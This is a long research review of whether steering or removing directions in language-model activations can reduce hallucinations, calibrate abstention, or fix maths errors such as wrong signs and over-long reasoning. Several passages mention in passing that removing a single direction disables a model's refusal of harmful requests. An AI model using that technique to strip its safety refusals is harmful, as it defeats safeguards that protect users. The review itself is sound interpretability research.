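| Model | Truthful | Main score | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 99% → 98% |
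| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 93% → 84% |

Alpaca became twice as truthful and almost never avoided the question, so its gain came from giving different answers rather than abstaining. In Vicuna, part of the gain came from less informative answers. As Li and colleagues strengthened the intervention in LLaMA, the main score rose and then fell, while the model answered "I have no comment" increasingly often.

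These impressive results don't show that steering fixes hallucination in general, because the directions came from other questions in the same benchmark. Alpaca's accuracy on the multiple-choice version rose only from 27.8 to 31.9 per cent, so part of the improvement may come from the model answering trick questions more cautiously. For LLaMA, putting example questions and answers in the prompt gave a main score of 49.5 per cent, compared with 43.5 for steering and 51.4 for both together.

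Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions to other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent on TriviaQA. In both tests the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than a false one written by GPT-4, which is much easier than producing the answer.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Detection Without Correction*. Seven models with up to 7 billion parameters wrote free-form answers to 500 TriviaQA questions. For each model, the researchers computed a direction from its right and wrong answers and added it at six strengths, some positive and some negative. No wrong answer became right in any model at any strength.

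We would expect this if the models lacked the facts. But the edit was also much more limited than that of Li and colleagues, acting at only one layer and one position, just before the first word of the answer. Six of the seven models also had no chat training. The result of exactly zero is odd too, because Qwen 2.5 7B got about 180 questions wrong, and an edit that often changed its answers would probably have made a few of them right by luck. The edit may have left most answers unchanged, or damaged them. Roy and colleagues say they can't tell whether the direction has no causal role or their edit was badly calibrated.

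Siu and colleagues improved Llama's accuracy on factual questions by adding vectors, but it stayed very low. Neither result rules out a better edit, though they suggest that the large gains on TruthfulQA depend on the kind of question. When a model repeats a misconception, the correction was often in its training data too, whereas it may never have learned the answer to an obscure trivia question.

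### Fewer errors or fewer answers?

Steering can also lower the number of wrong answers by making a model abstain more. This is useful only if the model abstains mainly on the questions it would have got wrong.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives enough numbers to check. The researchers computed a direction from questions on which Gemma 3 27B had high or low confidence in its best answer compared with abstaining, and steered along it both ways. At the low-confidence extreme, the model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions and got 59.2 per cent of the rest right. At the high-confidence extreme, it abstained on 7 per cent and got 53.7 per cent of the rest right. For every 100 questions, that means:

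| | Steered to low confidence | Steered to high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong | 13.7 | 43.1 |
| Abstained | 66.5 | 7.0 |

Going from high to low confidence removes about 29 wrong answers, but also 30 right ones. If the model had skipped questions at random and its accuracy had stayed at 53.7 per cent, it would have given 15.5 wrong answers instead of 13.7. Nearly all of the fall in errors therefore comes from answering fewer questions, and the model is only slightly better than chance at skipping the ones it would get wrong.

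The form of the test can also affect how often a model abstains. In this experiment, abstaining was one of the answer options. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models often pick an "Unknown" option because it is there. Replacing the word with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by only 2.5 percentage points on average. A higher abstention rate on this kind of test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at identifying questions it can't answer.

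When Lim and colleagues added their abstention direction to models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the models abstained in free text on 88 to 93 per cent of the TriviaQA questions they had previously answered. The researchers didn't measure whether the original answers were right, but all of these questions are answerable, so the edit must have suppressed many correct answers. They had chosen a strength that produced nearly as much abstention as possible, and a weaker edit might have been more selective.

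Steering a model towards "I don't know" can replace one hallucination with another. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Qwen model replied that no such person existed, although the answer is Cleopatra. GPT-4o mini, which judged the responses, counted rejecting a question's premise as abstaining. On the three benchmarks used to find the direction, most of the Qwen responses it counted as abstentions also attempted an answer.

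The same thing happened when the user supplied a text. One of the three directions that Lim and colleagues combined came from SQuAD2, a benchmark in which only some passages contain the answer. They added this direction while Llama answered a question about what a computer network had installed in 1999. The passage gave the answer, but the edited model replied that the text had no information about it. Such an edit might stop a model from inventing an answer when the text has none, but it can also make the model miss answers the text does contain. Conditional steering, which Siu and colleagues tried, is one way to limit this damage.

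Training may teach a model when to abstain more precisely than steering can, because it can change many directions at once and make the change depend on the question. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) used a single example to train a reasoning model to change when it abstains. In Qwen3-4B, the update was almost at a right angle to the one for safety refusal, with a cosine of −0.03. After training, the model refused 98.4 per cent of harmful requests, up from 93.8, and none of the harmless ones. This is a cleaner separation than Lim and colleagues got by steering, although the two studies used different models and changed abstention in different ways.

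Even with training, it is easy to mistake better answers for better abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared models trained to abstain with a simpler approach, in which the model answers every question and a separate confidence estimate is used to choose which answers to show. The trained models did better because they answered better, not because they chose better when to abstain. The researchers therefore propose training a model only for accuracy and using the confidence estimate for abstention. This also lets the user choose how often the model answers, which isn't possible with a model trained to abstain.

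The confidence estimate can also come from the probabilities that a model gives to the words of its own answer. Roy and colleagues compared their probes with the average of these probabilities. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the average was lower for a wrong answer than for a right one 75 per cent of the time, while the probe ranked the wrong answer as less reliable 67 per cent of the time. The probe's only advantage was that it could flag a likely error before the model had written anything.

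## Is there one direction for wrong maths answers?

Anyone who hopes to fix wrong maths answers by removing a direction is relying on three premises:

1. Wrong answers share a signal in the model's activations.
2. That signal causes the errors.
3. Once it is gone, the model gives the right answer.

One direction largely controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the model is already able to answer them. For wrong maths answers, the evidence for a shared signal is good only within one type of problem at a time. Steering along such signals has barely improved any model's answers, and research on how models do arithmetic suggests why.

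### Do wrong answers share a signal?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones on seven sets of questions. Two of the sets were maths, SVAMP (simple arithmetic) and GSM8K (harder word problems). The others covered general knowledge, reading comprehension and biology. Probes transferred well between general-knowledge sets, but not between the maths sets and the others. A probe trained on six sets at once still didn't work properly on the seventh.

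They also compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after each is scaled to length one. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better. Two random directions in the main model's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a real overlap, and "orthogonal" is too strong a word for these pairs. But removing one direction would still leave most of the other. If their cosine is c, the other keeps √(1 − c²) of its length, which is 87 per cent when c is 0.5.

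In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found even smaller cosines. They computed a difference-in-means direction from right and wrong answers to each of three sets of questions, on general science, biology and popular misconceptions. In two Llama models and a small Qwen model, every pair of directions had an absolute cosine below 0.16. The highest cosine was about 0.3 in both a larger Qwen model and a Gemma model.

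None of these sets was about maths, and some of the apparent separation may be noise. Armstrong and colleagues used each direction to answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest component along it. In the small Qwen model, the biology direction did no better on biology questions than picking the option the model gave the highest probability. The science direction beat that baseline by 20 percentage points on the same questions. The researchers attribute the biology direction's poor result to its examples, some of which were borderline and made the direction noisy. A badly estimated direction has a low cosine with almost any other direction, so the low cosine between science and biology doesn't show that the model represents them separately.

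The results for misconceptions are more convincing. In the three smallest models, the direction computed from misconceptions improved accuracy on these questions by 38 to 45 points, compared with 5 to 13 points for the science direction.

One result seems to suggest the opposite. In *SelectTTRL*, Li, Yue and Gao (2026) computed correctness directions from six sets of questions, none of them specifically about maths, and measured how closely a model's activations on several hundred maths problems lined up with each direction. The model tended to solve problems with a closer match more often, with average correlations between 0.53 and 0.64. But this compares different problems, so the directions may only reflect how hard each problem is.

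### Probes that detect arithmetic errors

Probes can detect errors in simple arithmetic very well. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had the chat version of Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers. It got fewer than 2 per cent of the sums wrong, so they collected enough wrong answers to build a balanced set. They read the activations at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. One probe predicted the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the hundreds digit of the right answer. If the two digits differed, they counted the answer as a predicted error.

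Most versions of this detector were more than 90 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Without further training, the detectors were about 85 per cent accurate on word problems in which the model wrote each step as an equation. When the model wrote its working in ordinary prose, similar detectors were at most 72 per cent accurate.

So mistakes in addition leave a common trace, which carries over from bare sums to word problems. This is compatible with the poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues found, because nearly all of these word problems were additions.

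However, a trace found by comparing two digits may not be a direction that can be removed. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 if the digit the model is about to write is even and −1 if it is odd, and a second number does the same for the right digit. When the model is right, the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). When it writes a digit of the wrong parity, the activation is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Comparing the two numbers detects every such error. But if all four cases are equally common, right and wrong answers both average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and the recipe gives no direction to remove.

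Gemma's representation of digits is also more complicated than a single direction. A probe that read the digit off one direction failed, while a probe that used two directions and treated the digits as points around a circle worked well. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether a single direction could detect errors. The linear probes that Azizian and colleagues trained on GSM8K suggest that there is some linear signal for errors on word problems.

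### Does the signal cause the errors?

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones might be detecting something that merely accompanies errors, such as difficulty or low confidence. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied confidence separately in three 32-billion-parameter models that reason at length before answering. Whenever a model reached a possible answer, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed a confidence direction as the difference between the model's mean activations for high and low ratings.

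In each model, the confidence directions from three maths sets and two sets of science and general-knowledge questions had cosines of at least 0.85 with each other. Confidence therefore seems to have a much more general direction than correctness, although the confidence questions all used the same wording, which probably made the directions more alike.

When Cheng and colleagues added a small multiple of the confidence direction throughout the reasoning, average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, whereas it should have risen if low confidence caused wrong answers. The main effect was that the models stopped checking their answers sooner. Part of the reason may be that in 84 to 89 per cent of the original attempts, the models never proposed more than one distinct answer, so raising their confidence could seldom lead them to choose a better one.

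Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of correctness itself in *ChainSearch*. They trained a very small model, with 3 million parameters, to combine given numbers to reach a target. In a smaller version of the puzzle, the numbers might be 2, 3 and 10 and the target 32. Multiplying 3 by 10 and adding 2 solves it, but adding 2 and 3 first leaves 5 and 10, which can't make 32. The model writes out its steps and can go back when it gets stuck, so researchers can label every step by whether the target is still reachable, as well as the final answer.

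Linear probes ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94 per cent of the time near the end of an attempt, and less accurately, though still well above chance, early on. The late signal may reflect success rather than help to produce it, because the model has written most of its solution by then.

Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model along the probes' directions, along differences in means, and along vectors optimised to make right answers more likely. They varied the layer, position, strength and sign. In their main comparison on 256 problems, no edit corrected more than 5 answers, and the edits that corrected 5 made 3 or 4 right answers wrong. One edit that used the probes' directions corrected 3 answers and made 7 wrong. Steering more often mostly made more right answers wrong. The edits did change how long the attempts were and how often the model backtracked, so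 they were strong enough to have some effect.

A larger model might respond better, but the evidence is weak. Li, Yue and Gao added their direction while Qwen3-8B worked on 30 problems from the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The number of right answers rose from 9 to 10, and doubling the strength made the model worse. Steering helped less on a set of 500 easier problems. In one of the successes they describe, the original model repeated itself until it ran out of space, while the steered model finished its solution, so the improvement came from finishing rather than from correcting a calculation.

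A model's maths is also easy to damage, so a drop in accuracy after an edit doesn't show that the edited direction had anything to do with maths. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B normally solved 64 per cent of GSM8K problems. Steering it either way along a maths direction lowered this to 36 to 38 per cent at moderate strength and 4 to 7 per cent at high strength. Strong steering along random directions did similar harm.

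### Erasing the signal

All of these steering experiments added or subtracted vectors. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, also tried erasing a signal, although mostly on medical exam questions. Liu studied mistakes by Llama 3.1 8B on questions that it got right in at least six out of ten attempts. These mistakes should be among the easiest to fix, because the model can clearly answer the questions.

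A linear probe could distinguish these mistakes from others with 71.6 per cent accuracy, only slightly better than the 66.7 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common type. Liu tried 29 ways of steering on 1,273 questions, and none improved accuracy. Four further attempts on science and maths questions from MMLU also failed. Steering for refusal worked in the same set-up, so a programming mistake is unlikely to explain these failures.

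Liu then erased the signal with LEACE, which prevents any linear classifier from detecting a concept. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas erasing random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points over ten trials. The signal therefore affected the answers, but it helped the model get them right. One reason may be that it overlaps with the model's general signal for correctness. The direction separating these mistakes from mistakes due to missing facts had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the direction separating wrong answers from right ones. Liu concludes that the signal is entangled with the computation that produces the answer.

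Removal made the answers worse in this experiment, which is the closest to the one the reader had in mind. It didn't test arithmetic directly, though, and the edits relied on a weak probe.

### Is the right answer there to uncover?

Removing a direction could fix a wrong answer only if the model had calculated the right one and something else was overriding it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete short problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any working, and found a different kind of failure.

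The models relied on many separate neurons that each follow a simple rule, rather than on a general procedure like the column method taught in schools or a memorised list of every answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule gives the answer 158, but together the rules make it more likely than any other number.

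To check that the rules matter, the researchers took one rule at a time and switched off all the neurons that followed it. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell more on problems the rule applied to than on others. The researchers also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

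A toy example shows why this kind of error is hard to delete. Suppose these rules contribute to the model's answer to 226 − 68:

| Rule | Support for 158 | Support for 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 2 | 2 |
| Result ends in 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Result is in the 150s | 0.2 | 0 |
| Result is in the 160s | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The rule for the 150s is too weak, and the rule for the 160s is active when it shouldn't be, so the model answers 168. Deleting the rule for the 160s would fix this sum, but the model needs that rule when 168 is the right answer, as in 236 − 68. If neither of these two rules were active, 158 and 168 would tie at 4, and deleting either of the remaining rules would leave them tied. The model would need an extra rule to break the tie.

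Different arithmetic problems can also go wrong through different rules. For each of the four basic operations, about 45 per cent of the important neurons were specific to that operation, so a direction that helped with subtraction might do nothing for multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that improving arithmetic may require changing the model's training or design, rather than steering its activations. But they didn't test steering, and their models treat a number such as 226 as a single token. Models that process numbers digit by digit, or write out their working, may calculate differently.

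Sun and colleagues cite later studies that found that models represent numbers along lines, around circles and on helices. Removing a direction from a circle can create new errors. If the digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced around a circle, 1 might be at (0.81, 0.59) and 9 at (0.81, −0.59). Removing the direction of the second coordinate moves both to (0.81, 0), so this representation no longer distinguishes 1 from 9 for later layers.

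Sun and colleagues trained a probe that could read the correct hundreds digit from Gemma's activations even when Gemma was about to write the wrong one, which is the best evidence that models contain the right answer. They also checked whether the probe was doing the addition itself. The numbers to be added were readable in an early layer, but the right answer was readable only much later, which suggests that the probe relied on the model's own computation. Even so, they think the activations probably contain only partial and noisy information about the answer, which the probe learns to clean up.

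Getting the model to use that information was much harder than reading it. When the detector flagged a step in a word problem, the researchers told the model that the step looked wrong and had it try again. With the best wording, the model corrected 11.8 per cent of the 178 mistakes the detector had caught. The model didn't change any of the 22 correct steps that the detector had wrongly flagged.

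### When a habit gets in the way

Removing a direction is more likely to work when a model can already solve a problem but some habit stops it. For example, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports that in some answers where models had wrongly written a minus sign, removing one direction made the other sign more likely at that point. The test measured only the sign, not whether the rest of the answer was then correct. Nwadike and colleagues also cite studies in which steering models away from excessive second-guessing made them more accurate.

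One way to look for such cases is to give a model the same problem many times. If it never gets the right answer, there may be no correct calculation to uncover. Even if it sometimes does, removal may still fail. All the mistakes Liu studied were on problems the model sometimes got right, yet steering didn't fix them. Taking the most common of ten answers worked better, raising accuracy on new questions by 7.4 points. For removal to help, the habit must also have a direction that the calculation doesn't depend on.

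## Can one specific kind of maths mistake be removed?

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a November 2026 study, is the closest test so far. It examines solutions in which a model gets one plus or minus sign wrong but the rest of the calculation right. Pushing against a single direction often changed the incorrect sign, but it usually changed correct minus signs too, so the direction represents the sign rather than the mistake.

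Other researchers have edited models to prevent behaviours that interfere with solving maths problems, such as ending their reasoning too soon or repeating themselves until they run out of space. These edits raised scores, but probably mostly by letting the models give answers they could already work out.

### A wrong sign in a correct calculation

The first task in the sign-error study was to calculate the determinant of a four-by-four grid of numbers. One way to do this is to multiply each number in the top row by the determinant of a smaller grid, then combine the four results with the signs +, −, +, −. In one attempt by Qwen 2.5 72B, the third number was −4 and the smaller determinant was 30, so the third term should have been +(−4 × 30) = −120. The model put a minus sign in front instead, which turned the term into +120:

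- Correct: 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83
- Qwen: 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323

The second task was integration by parts, a calculus method based on the formula ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du. Many problems need the formula more than once, which puts a minus sign in front of a bracket that contains another minus sign. For example, −2(xeˣ − eˣ) equals −2xeˣ + 2eˣ, and the mistake is to write −2eˣ instead of +2eˣ.

Five open models attempted 18,145 problems between them. Language-model judges picked out the solutions in which the first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign, and people checked the ambiguous ones. These solutions, plus correct ones for comparison, made up 3,253 cases. The researchers used 1,000 of them to choose which layers to edit, then settled on their main predictions before testing the other 2,253.

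The mistake may matter less for newer models. In the benchmark behind the determinant problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no sign errors at all.

### A direction taken from the output weights

The researchers didn't compute their direction by subtracting averages. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation x with a list of weights for that token. If w₋ and w₊ are the lists for the minus and plus signs, the lead of minus over plus is

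x·w₋ − x·w₊ = x·(w₋ − w₊).

So w₋ − w₊ is the direction that favours minus over plus. The researchers adjusted it for a rescaling step before the scoring, then scaled it to a unit vector u.

A difference-in-means direction for this mistake would come from comparing activations at wrong signs with activations at right ones. Using the output weights instead avoids the usual problem that wrong answers tend to come from harder questions, but then the direction is built without any information about which signs are right. The component along u is high when the model is about to write a minus, whether or not a minus is correct.

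Removing this direction completely would be pointless. If the final activation has no component along u, plus and minus get exactly the same score, so the model no longer prefers either sign anywhere. The researchers instead edited the outputs of two late layers in each model, at the token just before the sign. If h is a layer's output, the edit is

h′ = h − αu(u·h).

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary removal, but the main results use α = 3, which reverses the component. A component of 4 becomes 0 with α = 1 and −8 with α = 3. With α = 3, the layer therefore pushes the answer towards plus twice as strongly as it previously pushed it towards minus. Of 163 held-out determinant errors in Llama 3.3 70B, the edit changed the sign in only 14 with α = 1, compared with 32 with α = 2 and 71 with α = 3.

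To test the edit, the researchers fed each model's own solution back to it token by token, made the edit just before the sign in question, and checked whether plus or minus now had the higher score. This keeps everything before the sign as the model first wrote it, but it doesn't show that the model would go on to reach the right answer. The researchers also let some edited models carry on writing, and the few results they could score agreed with this test. When the edit was strong, the solutions often ended without a readable answer.

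### Correct minus signs change too

These are the numbers of signs that the edit changed in the held-out cases, with α = 3:

| Model and task | Minus signs in wrong solutions | Minus signs in correct solutions | Plus signs in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, integration | 13 of 14 (93%) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, determinants | 42 of 121 (35%) | 74 of 76 (97%) | 0 of 54 |
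| Mistral Small 24B, integration | 39 of 56 (70%) | 71 of 91 (78%) | 62 of 65 (95%) |
| Mistral Small 24B, determinants | 39 of 114 (34%) | 53 of 90 (59%) | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| Gemma 3 27B, integration | 15 of 28 (54%) | 63 of 150 (42%) | no cases |
| Gemma 3 27B, determinants | 17 of 41 (41%) | 70 of 93 (75%) | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, integration | 10 of 25 (40%) | 0 of 50 | no cases |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, determinants | 6 of 25 (24%) | 49 of 123 (40%) | 0 of 18 |
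| Phi-4 14B, integration | 3 of 68 (4%) | 0 of 93 | 0 of 53 |
| Phi-4 14B, determinants | 5 of 122 (4%) | 2 of 137 (1%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The results in the first column are high for every model except Phi-4. General damage to the models doesn't explain this, because equally large pushes along random directions changed only 1 of 923 signs. The highest result, 13 out of 14, rests on the fewest cases. A few of the changes weren't repairs. In 9 of Llama's 42 determinant cases, the edit changed a sign that was already right, and the sign error was elsewhere in the solution.

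The second column shows that the edit also changes minus signs in correct solutions. With Phi-4 excluded, it did so more often than in wrong solutions in six of the eight combinations of model and task. Llama has only one held-out case for integration, but with the discovery cases included, the edit changed all 24. Applying the edit throughout a determinant would fix about a third of Llama's wrong minus signs but also change nearly all of its correct ones. Limiting the edit to wrong minus signs would require knowing which ones are wrong, in which case they could be corrected directly.

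Qwen on integration is the exception, since the edit changed 10 of 25 minus signs in wrong solutions and none of the 50 in correct ones. The researchers don't explain this, but the model may have given correct minus signs a larger lead in probability over other symbols. If so, an edit of the right strength could change wrong signs and leave correct ones alone, even along a direction unrelated to correctness. This would work only when the wrong signs have the smaller lead.

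The damage to plus signs in Mistral follows from the formula. With α = 3, the edit multiplies a layer's component along u by −2. If the layer favoured plus, with a component of −4, the new component is 8 and the layer favours minus. The edit therefore pushes against whichever sign the layer favoured. If a layer always favours minus, the edit pushes only against minus.

### A habit that the model needs

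Some models have layers that push towards a minus sign whichever sign is correct, and the researchers call these layers stamps. Qwen has two, both late in the model. When Qwen correctly writes a plus, a layer between them pushes towards plus and outweighs them. Qwen writes a wrong minus when nothing opposes the stamps strongly enough. In the integration problems, it wrote a minus at all 111 places the researchers examined, and 36 of these were wrong.

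Other models have "amplifiers", layers that strengthen whichever sign the model has already selected. The researchers found no stamp for plus in any of the five models, and about two thirds of sign errors were wrong minus signs. One explanation is that written maths marks negative results, as in "−67", but usually leaves positive ones bare, so training on it makes a model more likely to produce a minus. Qwen already had the push towards minus before chat training.

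So this mistake comes partly from a habit, but Qwen relies on the same habit when a minus is correct. Removing it doesn't make Qwen better at choosing the sign the calculation needs. A repair would probably have to strengthen whatever overrides the habit.

One experiment suggests that a direction for the mistake would be hard to find in these layers. The researchers replaced a late layer's output during a wrong solution with its average output from correct solutions. In Llama, doing this at the most influential layer corrected 8 of 189 errors when the wrong and correct solutions had the same sign. So on average the layer's output is much the same for right and wrong signs, and a difference-in-means direction computed there might capture little of the mistake. The researchers leave open whether some other direction separates wrong minus signs from right ones.

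### Why Phi-4 resists

Before editing anything, the researchers measured the lead of the chosen sign after each layer. For each combination of model and task, the lead was largest in the last quarter of the layers in 70 to 100 per cent of the errors they could analyse. This is localisation, which means finding where in a network something happens. Steerability is whether an edit there changes what the model does.

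The edit can fail even when a model's decisions come late. Phi-4's decisions were the most consistently late of the five models (97 per cent on determinants and 100 per cent on integration), but the edit changed only about 4 per cent of its wrong minus signs. The researchers had predicted this failure before the final tests.

Part of the reason is that Phi-4 is extremely confident. Its median lead for the wrong sign on determinants was 17.8 logits, which makes that sign over 50 million times as probable as the other. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, typical leads were between about 5.5 and 7.5 logits, or roughly 250 to 1,800 times as probable. The strongest setting in the main tests left Phi-4 with about 58 per cent of its lead, so a lead of 17.8 would fall to about 10.3 and the model would still write the wrong sign.

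The other reason is that about 15 of Phi-4's layers push towards the sign it writes, and the two that the researchers edited supply only about a fifth of that push on determinant problems. Even replacing the outputs of all of these layers with their averages reduced that sign's lead by just 1.34 logits, so other parts of the network must be able to maintain it.

Much stronger edits did have an effect. Using α = 12 at a single layer changed 12 of 57 determinant errors. Calculating a separate strength for each error changed 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors. So the direction does affect Phi-4's choice of sign, but these edits overpower the model, which is very different from the clean removal that works on refusal. Removing the refusal direction at every layer deals with redundancy, but the same method can't be used on the sign direction, because removing it completely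 leaves the model with no preference between plus and minus.

### Reasoning that stops too soon

Some mistakes happen because a model reasons too briefly. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, studied three small reasoning models trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The models were less accurate than usual when their reasoning was very short, although one would expect short reasoning to go with easy problems and high accuracy.

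The researchers had the models solve 1,000 training problems from GSM8K. They then subtracted the average activation over answers with fewer than 100 tokens of reasoning from the average over answers with more than 1,000. They grouped the answers by reasoning length, not correctness, so they didn't have to find a direction for wrong answers.

Steering towards short reasoning lowered accuracy in all three models. On GSM8K, steering towards long reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model but lowered it by about 10 per cent in the smallest one. Because the effect varies between models, simply adding the vector would be a crude fix.

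ThinkEdit therefore changes only a few attention heads. The researchers measured how strongly each head's output pointed towards short reasoning and selected the top 2 per cent, most of them in the middle layers. They then used the weight edit from the refusal paper to remove the direction from these heads' output. The other heads can still produce it, and the edit changes only 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters.

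These are the percentages of right answers before and after the edit, averaged over ten runs:

| Benchmark | 14 billion parameters | 8 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8 → 93.5 | 82.3 → 89.0 | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| MMLU elementary maths | 95.1 → 96.5 | 96.0 → 96.1 | 68.5 → 86.2 |
| MATH, easiest level | 96.3 → 96.5 | 93.5 → 94.1 | 93.0 → 93.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 90.3 → 91.2 | 85.5 → 85.9 | 75.5 → 74.9 |
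| MATH-500 | 91.5 → 91.8 | 87.3 → 87.6 | 82.2 → 82.7 |

The average gain is 2.4 percentage points, but nearly half of the total gain comes from the smallest model's result on elementary maths. Without that result, the average is 1.3 points. On that test, the unedited model sometimes gave a number instead of picking one of the options, and the edited model followed the format more reliably.

The clearest evidence is on GSM8K, where all three models improved by 2.7 to 6.7 points, much more than scores varied between runs. The direction also came from GSM8K problems, so we would expect it to work best there. On the hardest MATH problems, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.9.

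Among the shortest answers, accuracy rose by an average of 5.4 percentage points. For example, the shortest 5 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K answers averaged 73 tokens of reasoning before the edit and 93 after it, and accuracy rose from 88.9 to 97.1 per cent. The shortest answers before and after the edit may be to different problems, so this doesn't show that the 20 extra tokens corrected particular mistakes.

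Overall, the results fit the idea that the edit weakened a habit of rushing. The models improved most on problems they could usually solve already, and hardly at all on the hardest ones.

### Reasoning that never stops

The opposite fault is more common in some models, which reason for so long that they run out of tokens before they answer. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model access to its own weights and its results on practice problems. The model could run code and test edits to its weights, but it couldn't use training to find those edits.

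In one session, the model had a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. It ran out of tokens on 80.5 per cent of the practice problems, but 96 per cent of the answers it finished were right. It compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers, and first tried removing the difference in the late layers, where it was largest. In its own tests, these edits mostly made things worse.

It then moved to layer 8. It took the average activation over 20 unfinished answers minus the average over 20 finished ones, scaled this to a unit vector u, and edited the two matrices through which the layer writes to the residual stream:

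W′ = W − 0.05u(uᵀW).

This is the weight edit from the refusal paper at a twentieth of its strength, in a single layer. Fan and colleagues tested it on 490 new problems, with eight answers each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent, as 289 answers changed from wrong to right and 247 from right to wrong. If the edit had no effect, a gain at least this large would have a 3.8 per cent chance of occurring, so this is fairly weak evidence for a very small improvement.

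The paper's headline gain of 6.6 points comes from a different session, in which the edit didn't use a direction. The model raised one parameter in all 48 of its linear-attention layers, which by its own account makes those layers forget earlier text faster. In a third session, it gained 4.0 points by editing along a direction between finished and unfinished answers, this time in the last layer. That edit subtracted five times the component along the direction, which reversed the component instead of removing it. Both sessions belong to a series of eight. In five of the eight, the model withdrew its edit or ended without one.

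We can check whether these gains need any improvement in the model's maths. Fan and colleagues count an unfinished answer as wrong. The original model finished 66.4 per cent of its answers and got 57.2 per cent right, so about 86 per cent of its finished answers were right. If the extra answers that each edit let the model finish were right equally often, the gains would be:

| Edit | Ran out of tokens | Expected gain | Actual gain |
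|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in the last layer | 33.6% → 28.8% | 4.8 × 0.86 = 4.1 points | 4.0 points |
| Parameter in 48 layers | 33.6% → 26.1% | 7.5 × 0.86 = 6.5 points | 6.6 points |

The match is very close, and finishing more answers is enough to explain both gains. The model's mathematical ability could still have changed, with improvements on some problems offsetting losses on others.

### The same gain without an edit

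This explanation has been tested more directly on a related edit of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. In a blog post from early November 2026, Takehi and colleagues described having an AI agent edit this model's weights. According to *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (2026), the agent was GPT-6 Astra. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) rebuilt the edit exactly and tested it, but they did not test the edits that the 27-billion-parameter model made to itself.

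On 93 per cent of its attempts at MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the small model repeated itself until it reached a limit of 32,768 tokens. The agent edited 64 columns of the output matrix in each of two layers, subtracting from each column six times its component along a direction that separates repetitive from normal text.

Yang and colleagues compared the edited model with the original when they turned off its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering:

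| Benchmark | Original | Edited | Original, thinking off | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.6% | 51.7% | 48.6% | 93% |
| GSM8K | 13.7% | 67.6% | 58.1% | 82% |

On MATH-500, the edit raised the score by 44.1 points. Turning thinking off, which changes no weights, raised it by 41.0 points, or 93 per cent as much. On a harder set of multiple-choice maths questions, turning thinking off produced 56 per cent of the edit's gain.

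The rest of the gain could still include some new ability. To test this, Yang and colleagues took the problems on which the original model always got stuck and gave it 32 attempts at each, using eight ways of stopping the repetition. This left 101 problems unsolved on each benchmark. They then gave each version of the model 32 fresh attempts at each of these. The edited model solved 36 from MATH-500 and 41 from GSM8K, but the original with thinking off solved 55 and 59.

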